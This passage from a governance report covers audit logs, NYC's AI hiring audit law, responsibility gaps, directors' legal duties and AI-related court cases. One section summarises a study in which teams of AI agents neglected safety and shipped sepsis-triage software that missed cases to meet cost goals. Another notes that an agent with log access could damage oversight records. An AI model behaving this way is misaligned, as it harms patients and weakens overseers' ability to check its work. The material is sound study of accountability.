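| A dated copy of the data room, with a fingerprint of every file | Whether a document was missing, or changed after the memo |
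| The exact versions and settings of the model and search software, with the instructions and stored notes | Whether the tested product wrote the memo |
| Every request from the deal team, including abandoned ones | Whether the team asked again until it got the answer it wanted |
| Every search, the passages it returned, and files that failed to open | Whether the tool saw the signed accounts and the legal disputes |
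| Every formula or program the tool ran, with its inputs and results | Where the $5 million from the warehouse entered the total twice |
| Every draft, with the name of whoever changed it | Whether a person or the tool removed a caveat |
| The time at which each checker opened each source, and what the checker corrected | Whether the review took place |

These records form the technical part of the decision record, the file that also shows who decided and why.

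The tool must not be able to alter the log. An agent with permission to edit the log could damage it without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old files when asked to free up space. A log that the model writes about itself is also just another model output, with the same weaknesses as the model's written reasoning. Ordinary software should record each request and action as it passes between the tool and the company's systems, and store the log where neither the tool nor the deal team can change it.

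Software can make tampering with the log detectable by computing a short code, called a fingerprint, from the contents of each entry. Even a small change to an entry produces a different fingerprint. If each entry also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later fingerprints. The company can send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the fingerprint the auditor holds.

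The manufacturer has to keep the log itself because it has forbidden the vendor to store the deal team's questions. Keeping the log is risky because it shows how high the manufacturer was willing to bid, and the manufacturer might have to hand it over in a lawsuit. The manufacturer should limit who can read the log and decide in advance how long to keep it.

### What happened when New York City made audits compulsory

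New York City has one of the few mandatory AI audit regimes with a track record. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an annual bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

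The audit calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. For the earlier shortlisting tool, which picked 40% of younger candidates and 20% of older ones, the ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that lawyers often use as a rule of thumb. But the law requires ratios only for race and gender, so the published audit would not have to mention age. It also would not have to report whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1.

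Few employers published audits. About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

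In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

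The New York evidence is more about whether audits took place than whether they improved the tools, so it doesn't show that AI audits don't work. It does show the risk of letting the audited party decide whether it needs an audit. The manufacturer would make the same mistake if it let the deal team decide which memos were important enough to examine.

### The auditor's independence

Under New York City's rules, an auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped build the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law, who disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. It also found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

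Bias from payment is hard to avoid, because somebody has to fund the audit. A firm that earns $60,000 for auditing a vendor's tool and hopes to sell the same vendor $1 million of consulting has an obvious reason to be lenient. A vendor can also commission several audits and show customers only the best one. If a tool has a serious flaw and each audit has an independent 40% chance of missing it, a vendor that commissions three audits has a 78% chance of getting at least one clean report. Buyers should ask for a list of every audit the vendor has commissioned, including unfinished ones.

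Who controls the scope can matter as much as who pays the fee. The deal team might ask an honest auditor to examine only how well the tool extracts contract terms, a task the tool does well, and leave out the savings forecasts. The report would be accurate, but directors who read only its conclusion might think it covered the whole memo. The board's audit committee should appoint the auditor, pay from its own budget and take the scope from the written requirements. The auditor should also be free to choose which memos to examine.

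Verma and colleagues say that outsiders doubt internal audits partly because companies rarely share the results. The manufacturer cannot publish an audit that reveals its bidding plans, but it can have the auditor send the full findings to the audit committee and management on the same day, before anyone softens them. It can also have any later changes recorded, with the reason for each. If the auditor finds a flaw in the product itself, the manufacturer can tell the vendor and ask whether other customers know.

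A full audit of a vendor may cost more than any single customer wants to pay. Twenty customers could each contribute $10,000 to a $200,000 audit, choose the auditor together and all receive the report. This would also make the auditor less dependent on the vendor. Each company would still have to audit its own use of the tool, because a shared report wouldn't cover whether that company's checkers opened the source documents, such as signed accounts.

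## Assigning accountability inside the company

An auditor may find that nobody opened the folder of legal disputes before the board voted. The manufacturer then has to decide who should explain this, and by then everyone has a reason to blame someone else. The vendor supplied the search software, the deal team wrote the instructions, two people checked the claims, and the board approved the purchase. The manufacturer should decide who is responsible for what before anyone starts work on the memo.

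### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition for public bodies in Europe, but it fits a company well. The board is the forum when the chief executive explains a failed purchase to it, and the shareholders are the forum when the directors explain the purchase at the annual meeting.

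Publishing an AI policy makes a company more transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability unless a particular forum examines what the company does. A manager who sends the board a report that nobody may question is not accountable either. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not occur and can be informal, such as a damaged reputation.

Accountability is different from causing a bad result, deserving blame for it or being liable for it. If the search software returns draft accounts and the memo overstates the rival's revenue, the software helped to cause the error, but it isn't accountable because it cannot justify its conduct or face consequences. Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. A board has to account for a purchase that fails despite careful work, although its members may deserve no blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay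 compensation or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on a company even when no employee was at fault.

Causes still matter because a forum usually has to find out what happened before it can judge anyone. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality among the steps of holding someone to account.

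### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers argue that AI can cause harm for which no one is responsible. The best-known version of this argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). One example in the paper is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

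The argument depends on five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Machines that learn during use behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machine has more information, works too fast or would cost too much to check.
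4. Society cannot do without them, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

Critics have challenged the link between responsibility and control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure but is responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a board that knows language models can invent figures is responsible for relying on one. According to the chapter, there could still be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm. That exception would rarely help the manufacturer, because fabrication, double counting and omissions are well-known failures.

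Unpredictability is also less of a problem when a company has measured the tool's error rate. Staff can then estimate how many of the memo's 120 claims will be false, even though nobody can predict which ones. Such statistics do not guarantee against errors, which is why Matthias dismisses them in a footnote, but a board can still use them to explain why it accepted an error rate of 1%.

Matthias objects to having a human expert check every output, because nobody would need the machine if such experts were available. This may be true of Matthias's example, a cancer-detection system for rural areas without specialists, but in the acquisition the tool saves work even if people check its most important results. Fully checking the 15 material claims takes about 45 hours, and reading thousands of documents would take far longer. The objection is stronger for omissions, since people cannot easily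 supervise a search that they do not have time to repeat.

The manufacturer could also do without the tool, since companies bought their rivals long before AI. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents Matthias's argument as a dilemma between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. He thinks some of these gaps in responsibility are welcome. But directors have to justify spending $400 million of other people's money, and they could hardly tell shareholders that such a gap is welcome.

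A few philosophers would hold the AI system itself responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges the assumption that this is impossible. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher List compares AI systems with organisations, which people already hold responsible as groups. Whatever its merits, this view gives the manufacturer little practical help. The board can stop using the tool, but reprimanding a current tool would not make it suffer.

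Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible process that people can adapt. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard describes demanding answers as one way people locate responsibility. A company can assign responsibility in advance by naming the people who will have to answer. But naming someone does not make the choice fair, and Matthias's worry about control still applies if the company picks a person who could not have prevented the error.

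### Whose judgement the decision reflects

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) identifies a different problem with decision-support tools. A person still makes the decision, so there is usually someone to hold accountable, but the decision may not reflect that person's values. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank applicants without knowing how it weighs experience against education or diversity. If she follows the ranking, she bases her decision on priorities she didn't choose.

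The manufacturer would face this problem if it used a tool to shortlist finance directors. The tool might rank candidates who have completed many acquisitions above those who are good at controlling costs, and the board might not notice. Factual outputs can contain value judgements too. For example, labelling a supplier "low risk" depends on someone's decision about how much risk counts as low.

Zeiser suggests that decision-makers should understand and endorse the tool's priorities, adjust them, or use the tool only for information. For the shortlist, the board could set the weights itself before the tool processes any applications.

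### Many hands and the nearest person

Political scientists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where many people are responsible and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the barriers on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were at fault, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was hard to say how much each was to blame.

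A company can create the same problem through a series of reasonable steps. Nada and Andrew Kakabadse (2026), writing in Board Agenda, describe how boards hand over their judgement first to the vendor, then to the algorithm and finally to compliance staff. The problem gets worse when results are slow to appear. Bovens notes that people often leave an organisation before anyone can see that their decisions turned out badly, and the manufacturer will not know its merger savings for at least three years.

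When a forum cannot determine how each of many contributions led to a failure, it may hold the person closest to the failure responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in March 1979 and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

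Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that gave misleading information. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system protects it by absorbing the blame for its failures.

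A junior analyst could easily be held accountable for claims they had no time to check. Suppose the analyst has five hours to approve an acquisition memo with 15 material claims, which is enough time to check one properly and start on another. If a false claim gets through, the file will contain the analyst's signature, and everyone else will seem to have followed the procedure.

### Conditions for a fair assignment

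These cases suggest four conditions for holding someone accountable for a check or a decision: knowledge, authority to refuse, time and access to evidence.

The person accountable for a decision should know what the company tested the tool on, how often it was wrong and what priorities its recommendation reflects, because people cannot guard against a risk they have no way of knowing about. Avoiding this information does not remove their accountability. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light is responsible even if they never learned the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

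Authority to refuse gives the accountable person control. It is unfair to hold an in-house lawyer accountable for a claim if the chief executive can keep the lawyer's objection from the board. The accountable person also needs enough time and access to the original documents as well as the excerpts the tool displays. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to shut off the pumps but lacked the evidence to know that they should leave them running.

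When a condition is missing, accountability should move to whoever could have supplied it. If the chief executive allows five hours for 45 hours of checks, the chief executive answers for the claims nobody had time to check. The checker still answers for what they signed. A checker who has verified only one claim should sign for that claim alone and explain in writing why they didn't verify the others.

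### Roles in the acquisition

The manufacturer's company secretary is a sensible choice for tool owner because they manage the board's papers and can already suspend the tool.

| Role | Who holds it | Answers for | Answers to | Can refuse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool owner | Company secretary | Tests, versions, permissions and logs | Audit committee | Suspending the tool |
| Output auditor | Financial controller, with the in-house lawyer for contracts | The check of every material claim, and the search for omissions | Audit committee | Withholding approval of the memo |
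| Executive sponsor | Chief executive | The instructions to the tool, the timetable, the savings assumptions and the comparison with alternatives | Board | Withdrawing the proposal |
| Decision owner | Board | Whether to buy, at what price and why | Shareholders | Rejecting or postponing the purchase |

The board must also answer for the arrangement itself. It has to appoint suitable people and make sure they have the four things they need. For a smaller decision, such as where to lease a warehouse, the operations director might be the decision owner. The board would then answer only for delegating the decision sensibly and supervising the director.

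Nobody should hold two roles that conflict. The chief executive wants the purchase to go ahead and so should not audit the memo. The financial controller needs to be able to report directly to the audit committee and to have a bonus that does not depend on the deal. The deal team does most of the work with the tool, but it reports to the chief executive, who cannot simply blame the team or the software when answering to the board.

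### When a false claim passes every check

Even a careful company will sometimes miss a false claim. Suppose that 1% of the tool's material claims are false and the checkers catch 90% of those. Each material claim then has a 0.1% chance of being false and getting through. The chance that a memo with 15 material claims contains at least one undetected false claim is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, which is roughly one memo in 67.

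Suppose the memo states that the rival's main supply contract runs until 2031, but the supplier ends it in 2028 under a side letter, a separate agreement that changed its terms. The board has to explain the purchase to shareholders whatever went wrong, but who answers to the board or its audit committee depends on what the records show.

| What the records show | Who answers for the failure |
|---|---|
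| The side letter was in the data room, and the checkers had time to find it but never looked | Output auditor |
| The checkers asked for another week, and the chief executive refused | Executive sponsor |
| The vendor had replaced the model, and nobody had repeated the tests | Tool owner |
| The output auditor reported that the check was incomplete, and the directors voted anyway | Board |
| The seller had hidden the side letter, and everyone did their job | Nobody inside the company is at fault |

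More than one row can apply. In the last case, the board is still accountable because it has to explain why it relied on the seller's documents and what it will do differently. The company may also have a legal claim against the seller.

### The firm and the individual

Outsiders usually find it easiest to hold the whole firm to account, because they do not have to work out which employee did what. Bovens contrasts this with three ways of holding individuals to account. Under a hierarchical approach, the person at the top answers to outsiders for everyone and then questions subordinates. Under a collective approach, any member may have to answer for the whole organisation. Under an individual approach, each person answers for their own contribution.

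Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate form, because it matches the consequences to what each person did. If the manufacturer pays $400 million for a company worth $371 million, its shareholders lose $29 million. If only the firm is held accountable, the people who could have prevented the loss may lose nothing. But no employee could repay $29 million, and a search for guilty individuals can easily end with the junior analyst being blamed.

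The manufacturer can combine these approaches. The firm answers to outsiders, and the people listed in the table answer within the firm for their own roles. The directors answer together for the purchase, since Bovens thinks collective accountability can suit small groups that decide jointly, such as a cabinet. The record should still show how each director voted.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes consequences other than punishment, including correcting the error, compensating those harmed and preventing it from happening again. After an error like the double-counted warehouse, fixing the process that let it through would probably do more good than a reprimand.

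Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies have found a wide range of answers about whom people expect to take the blame, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. These expectations are also a poor guide to who deserves blame, as the headlines about Three Mile Island showed. The disagreement is a good reason to write down beforehand who is accountable, because colleagues who have never discussed it may each assume that someone else is responsible.

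### When the board overrides a correct tool

Suppose the tool estimates an 80% chance that the rival's largest customer will stay. If the customer left, the rival would be worth $40 million less. The 20% chance of that loss lowers the most the manufacturer should pay by $8 million, from $371 million to $363 million. A director then phones the customer and learns that it is negotiating with another supplier. The board now puts the chance of losing the customer at 60%, which lowers the limit to $347 million. Another bidder buys the rival for $360 million, and the customer stays.

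In hindsight, the manufacturer missed the chance to buy a company worth $371 million for $360 million. The board should still be able to defend its decision, because it had relevant evidence that the tool lacked. Its defence would be much weaker if the director had acted on a hunch. Shareholders should judge the board on what it knew and could have found out at the time of the vote.

A company can distort decisions if it requires written reasons only from people who override an AI tool, because following the tool becomes the safe choice for anyone worried about their career. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. The company should therefore also require written reasons from people who follow the tool.

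### When the tool has a better record than any person

Suppose a tool correctly predicts 92 of 100 contract renewals and the company's best manager correctly predicts 85. The operations director follows the tool on an important contract, and it is wrong. Following it was reasonable, because relying on the manager would have meant nearly twice as many errors. The director still has to show that the tool's record came from similar contracts and the current version of the tool, and that the company had a plan for the 8% of cases the tool would get wrong.

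If the company disciplines anyone who overrides the tool, the director no longer has the authority to reject its recommendations. The executive who made that rule should then answer for the tool's errors, because that executive in effect decided every contract.

A director cannot defend the acquisition itself by citing the tool's track record, because no tool has a track record on purchases like it. The tool's recommendation alone does not justify the deal.

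### When several agents wrote the memo

The problem of many hands can also arise among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

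The researchers made it impossible to meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the safety goal. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and sending the other 73 home at $500 each would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, which was above the cost goal.

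In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programming agents, which could not message one another. Software from teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two least capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the team on another task.

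The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act. They used another model to read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in the teams, where agents tended to keep to their assigned parts. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker on the news task, where it was consistent for only one model.

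Srinivasan and colleagues found that it did not reliably help to have agents review each other's work, give them a group chat, or tell every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most effective approach was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, the written requirements alone raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32.

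In a further experiment, closer to corporate work, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from waste management at a car plant to getting around sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised them above the single agent's score. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps between team and single-agent scores without an ethics lead.

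The study covered only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It measured safety and ethics, so it is only indirect evidence about whether teams of agents write accurate memos. But the same failure could easily cause the finished acquisition memo to omit a legal dispute that one agent had found.

The manufacturer should therefore make one agent responsible for the complete memo, let it reopen any other agent's work, and give all the agents a written list of what the memo must cover. The board cannot hold the lead agent accountable, so the human roles stay the same. The company secretary is accountable for testing the agents as a team, and the chief executive is accountable for how the deal team divided the work among them.

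### What the decision record contains

Cranefield and Oren point out that anyone who may later have to give an account needs to decide what information to preserve. The technical logs show how the tool produced the memo. The rest of the decision record should show how people used it:

- the question the board was deciding, and the alternatives it considered
- the memo exactly as the directors received it, with any later corrections
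- the list of material claims, with the person who checked each one, the evidence they used and what they could not verify
- the holder of each role, and any request for more time or documents that someone refused
- each director's maximum price before the discussion, and their vote
- the tool's recommendation, and the board's reasons for following or rejecting it
- objections, including those that the board overruled
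- each forecast, with the date on which someone will compare it with the result and the name of that person

The board's reasons should be specific enough for an outsider to test. For example, the entry on price might read: "We will pay up to $371 million. We value the rival at $236 million without savings, after removing sales booked early, and we value savings of $27 million a year at $135 million." A reader could check both figures and, if the purchase went badly, see which assumption failed. The reader would learn almost nothing from an entry stating that the board "considered the AI analysis and was satisfied."

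The Kakabadses observe that documents prove that a decision took place, but not that the board understood it. They suggest asking who could explain, if something went wrong, why the decision was reasonable at the time. The chair can test this before the vote by having a director who did not work on the deal explain the price to the others in plain language, without the memo. If no director can, the board is not ready to vote.

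The company secretary should close the record on the day of the vote and add anything later as a dated entry, so that nobody can rewrite the reasons once the decision's outcome is known. Some of the directors who voted will probably have left by the time the financial controller reports the actual savings to the audit committee, and their successors will need the record to judge the decision.

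## What directors and officers answer for in law

If the manufacturer buys the rival and the savings never appear, its directors have to explain the purchase to shareholders, but they don't automatically have to pay for the loss. Courts mostly consider how directors reached a decision and seldom how it turned out. The details depend on where the company is incorporated, which for most large American companies is Delaware.

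### Care, information and the business judgement rule

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of care. In Delaware, this includes informing themselves of all reasonably available material information before they decide, as Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*.

The state's supreme court enforced this duty in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, which leased railway wagons, had agreed to sell the company after a meeting of about two hours. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had not read the sale agreement, seen a valuation study or found out how he had arrived at the price. The court found them grossly negligent, even though they had long business experience and the buyer was offering far more than the market price of the shares.

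A board with an AI memo has much more to read than Trans Union's directors did, but it may know just as little about how the price was calculated. If nobody had recalculated the savings figure, the manufacturer's directors would have voted without learning that it counted the same $5 million twice.

Under the business judgement rule, Delaware judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. Unless the person suing shows otherwise, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Without such a rule, directors might refuse risky investments, because a judge who knows that an investment failed can easily conclude that it was foolish.

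If the board checked the memo, paid $371 million, and then lost $40 million when the largest customer left, the rule would almost certainly protect the directors. If they instead paid $400 million based on the unchecked memo, shareholders could argue that the correct savings total was available from the data room and that checking all 15 material claims would have cost $7,500. The directors might reply that they trusted the deal team. Petrin warns that the rule will not help directors if a court treats their reliance on AI as a failure to inform themselves.

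After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. Directors can therefore still owe damages for breaching the duty of oversight, which Delaware courts treat as part of the duty of loyalty. They breach it if they utterly fail to set up controls or consciously fail to monitor them. These claims are hard to win, though Petrin notes that courts have become more open to them where the risk is central to the business.

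Ignoring an audit could therefore expose directors to more liability than a careless vote would. Suppose an auditor reports that staff have stopped checking the tool's memos, and the directors do nothing for a year. A shareholder could argue that they consciously ignored a warning, which the exemption for carelessness would not cover.

### Relying on people and relying on software

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers information from any other person the company has chosen with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise.

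Lawyers generally read this section as not covering AI tools, because software is not an officer, an employee or any other kind of person, and Petrin agrees. Petrin adds that managers may not know how a tool works, what data it uses, whether its information was complete and accurate, or which alternatives it evaluated.

Directors can still rely on a person who has checked the tool's work. If the financial controller reports that the savings total is $27 million, section 141(e) protects directors who rely on that report, even if the controller started from an AI draft. But they must rely on it in good faith. Directors who know that the controller had only five hours to do 45 hours of checks would find it hard to say that they believed the report.

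Petrin borrows three conditions for a board's direct use of an AI tool from the rules on human experts. The board must use the output in good faith, make sure the question is within the tool's competence, and select the tool with reasonable care. Directors must also examine the output critically in light of what they know and other sources.

The manufacturer's tests provide evidence on competence and selection. If the tool found all 60 planted clauses, the board has a reason to use it for reading contracts, though not for forecasting savings. A board that meets all three conditions would have good evidence that it took care, but it would not gain the protection of section 141(e), because scholars have only drawn an analogy to it.

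### How British and Australian duties compare

| | Delaware | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Directors inform themselves of all material information reasonably available. Courts look for gross negligence. | Directors use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and exercise independent judgement. | Directors and officers show the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same office and circumstances. |
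| Protection for business decisions | Courts presume that directors acted properly. | There is no statutory rule, but judges seldom second-guess honest commercial decisions. | There is a statutory defence with four conditions. |
| Protection for relying on others | It covers listed kinds of people and records. | There is no equivalent list. | It covers listed kinds of people, if the director assesses their advice independently. |

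British law states the duty of independent judgement separately, in section 173 of the Companies Act 2006. Petrin thinks a board might breach it by relying too heavily on AI advice. An English judge said that a director breaches their duty by letting a dominant fellow director "bamboozle" them into giving up their responsibilities altogether. Bell (2026) observes in *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI, with its confident tone, can bamboozle people too.

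Bell is Chief Justice of New South Wales, and the lecture covers the Australian rules in detail. To use the business judgement defence, a director must make the decision in good faith for a proper purpose and have no material personal interest in it. The director must also be as well informed as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Courts can accept a belief as rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, as long as it is arguable.

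A director whose only reason is that the tool recommended the purchase would struggle to meet that last requirement. Bell considers it extremely doubtful that such a director could use the defence. A director who can explain why the rival is worth $236 million without savings and $371 million with them has a reason of their own, even if it later proves wrong.

Australian directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell points out that an AI system is none of these. Suppose a board asks its deal team to value a target and the team simply passes on an AI tool's figure. Bell asks whether this would in substance be a delegation to AI, which the law does not allow, and leaves the question open. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a board paper, how they verified the result and whether they consider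 it reliable.

### ASIC v Bekier and the board pack

*ASIC v Bekier* is the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' own use of AI, according to Bell, although the dispute was not about AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued 11 current and former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment. The case concerned Star's dealings with Suncity, a company that brought gamblers to Star's casinos, and misleading statements to Star's bank about customers' use of payment cards.

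In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Mathias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. He dismissed the case against seven former non-executive directors. The other two executives had admitted breaches in 2025.

The non-executives argued that managers had not told them about important risks and that key details were deep inside long board packs. Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, explain that the non-executives could rely on the chief executive and general counsel to report serious risks, but neither did. ASIC could not prove that a reasonable non-executive with the same knowledge would have taken the steps it said these directors should have taken. The judge still expressed concern at how rarely they had pressed managers with difficult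 questions.

The judge made his remarks on AI while discussing the board packs, which ran to hundreds of pages. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes his comparison of a modern pack to "an electronic publishing project". He suggested that managers include so much partly to protect themselves from criticism. Boards must control how much they receive, and he thought that open, principled use of technology could help them cope with the volume.

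He saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using AI to navigate board papers, but said that using AI summaries as a substitute for careful reading "would warrant caution". He also advised boards to adopt formal AI policies and not to "wink at" informal use. The duty of care remains personal and requires "informed human judgment", a phrase quoted by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026).

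The result did not depend on these remarks, so later courts do not have to follow them. The events took place before ChatGPT's release, and the court did not have to decide whether a director who reads only an AI summary has done enough. Bell has endorsed the advice on policies, which suggests that other Australian judges may find it persuasive.

A director who reads only summaries may still be at legal risk, despite the non-executives' success. Furness and colleagues report that the court treated some people as knowing what was in documents they had received, even when the covering email said only "FYI". If a director receives a 400-page pack but reads only a two-page AI summary that omits a warning on page 310, a claimant could argue that the director had the warning all along. The excuse that a warning was hard to find may also weaken as software gets better at finding them.

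Martin argued that the chief executive decided which matters went to the board and that other people had the same information. The court found against her, holding that she had to inform and advise the board even though the decision was not hers. By the same reasoning, if the manufacturer's in-house lawyer is senior enough to count as an officer and finds a false material claim in an AI memo, telling the chief executive may not be enough.

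Bekier's business judgement defence failed partly because the minutes recorded no decision to continue dealing with Suncity. A company can similarly come to rely on an AI tool without deciding to. If directors never discuss whether to accept the tool's forecasts, they may have no decision for the defence to protect.

In June the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). It also banned Bekier from managing companies for six years and Martin for seven. Both filed notices of appeal on 14 July 2026, so a higher court may change the findings against them. ASIC has confirmed it will not appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executives, according to Business News Australia's *Former Star Entertainment CEO Matt Bekier hit with six-year ban*.

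### Executives who followed ChatGPT

In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, another case from 2026, two directors followed ChatGPT when it framed a dispute between shareholders as a matter of employment law. Employment law covers whether a company may dismiss someone and what it owes them, while a shareholder dispute is about who owns and controls the company and what the owners have agreed.

Suppose a company wants to dismiss a founder who works for it and owns 30% of its shares. A chatbot could correctly describe the notice period and dismissal procedure, and the company could follow both, but the founder would still own the shares and keep any right to block major decisions. Because accurate advice can address the wrong kind of dispute, someone who knows the law has to decide what kind it is before anyone asks a tool how to handle it.

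The best-documented case is *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), from Delaware's Court of Chancery. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would pay $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so it would owe the full amount once revenue reached about $150 million.

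The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for listed kinds of serious misconduct. In May 2025 its finance staff forecast a base-case earnout of $191.8 million if *Subnautica 2* was released that August. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

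Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the three leaders would probably not remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation. The message the court quotes came from Park, although Bell's lecture attributes the warning to Krafton's legal team.

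Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He went ahead anyway and, at the chatbot's suggestion, set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT later produced a strategy in case the negotiations failed. It included presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, locking down the studio's access to its publishing platform, and preparing material for a legal defence.

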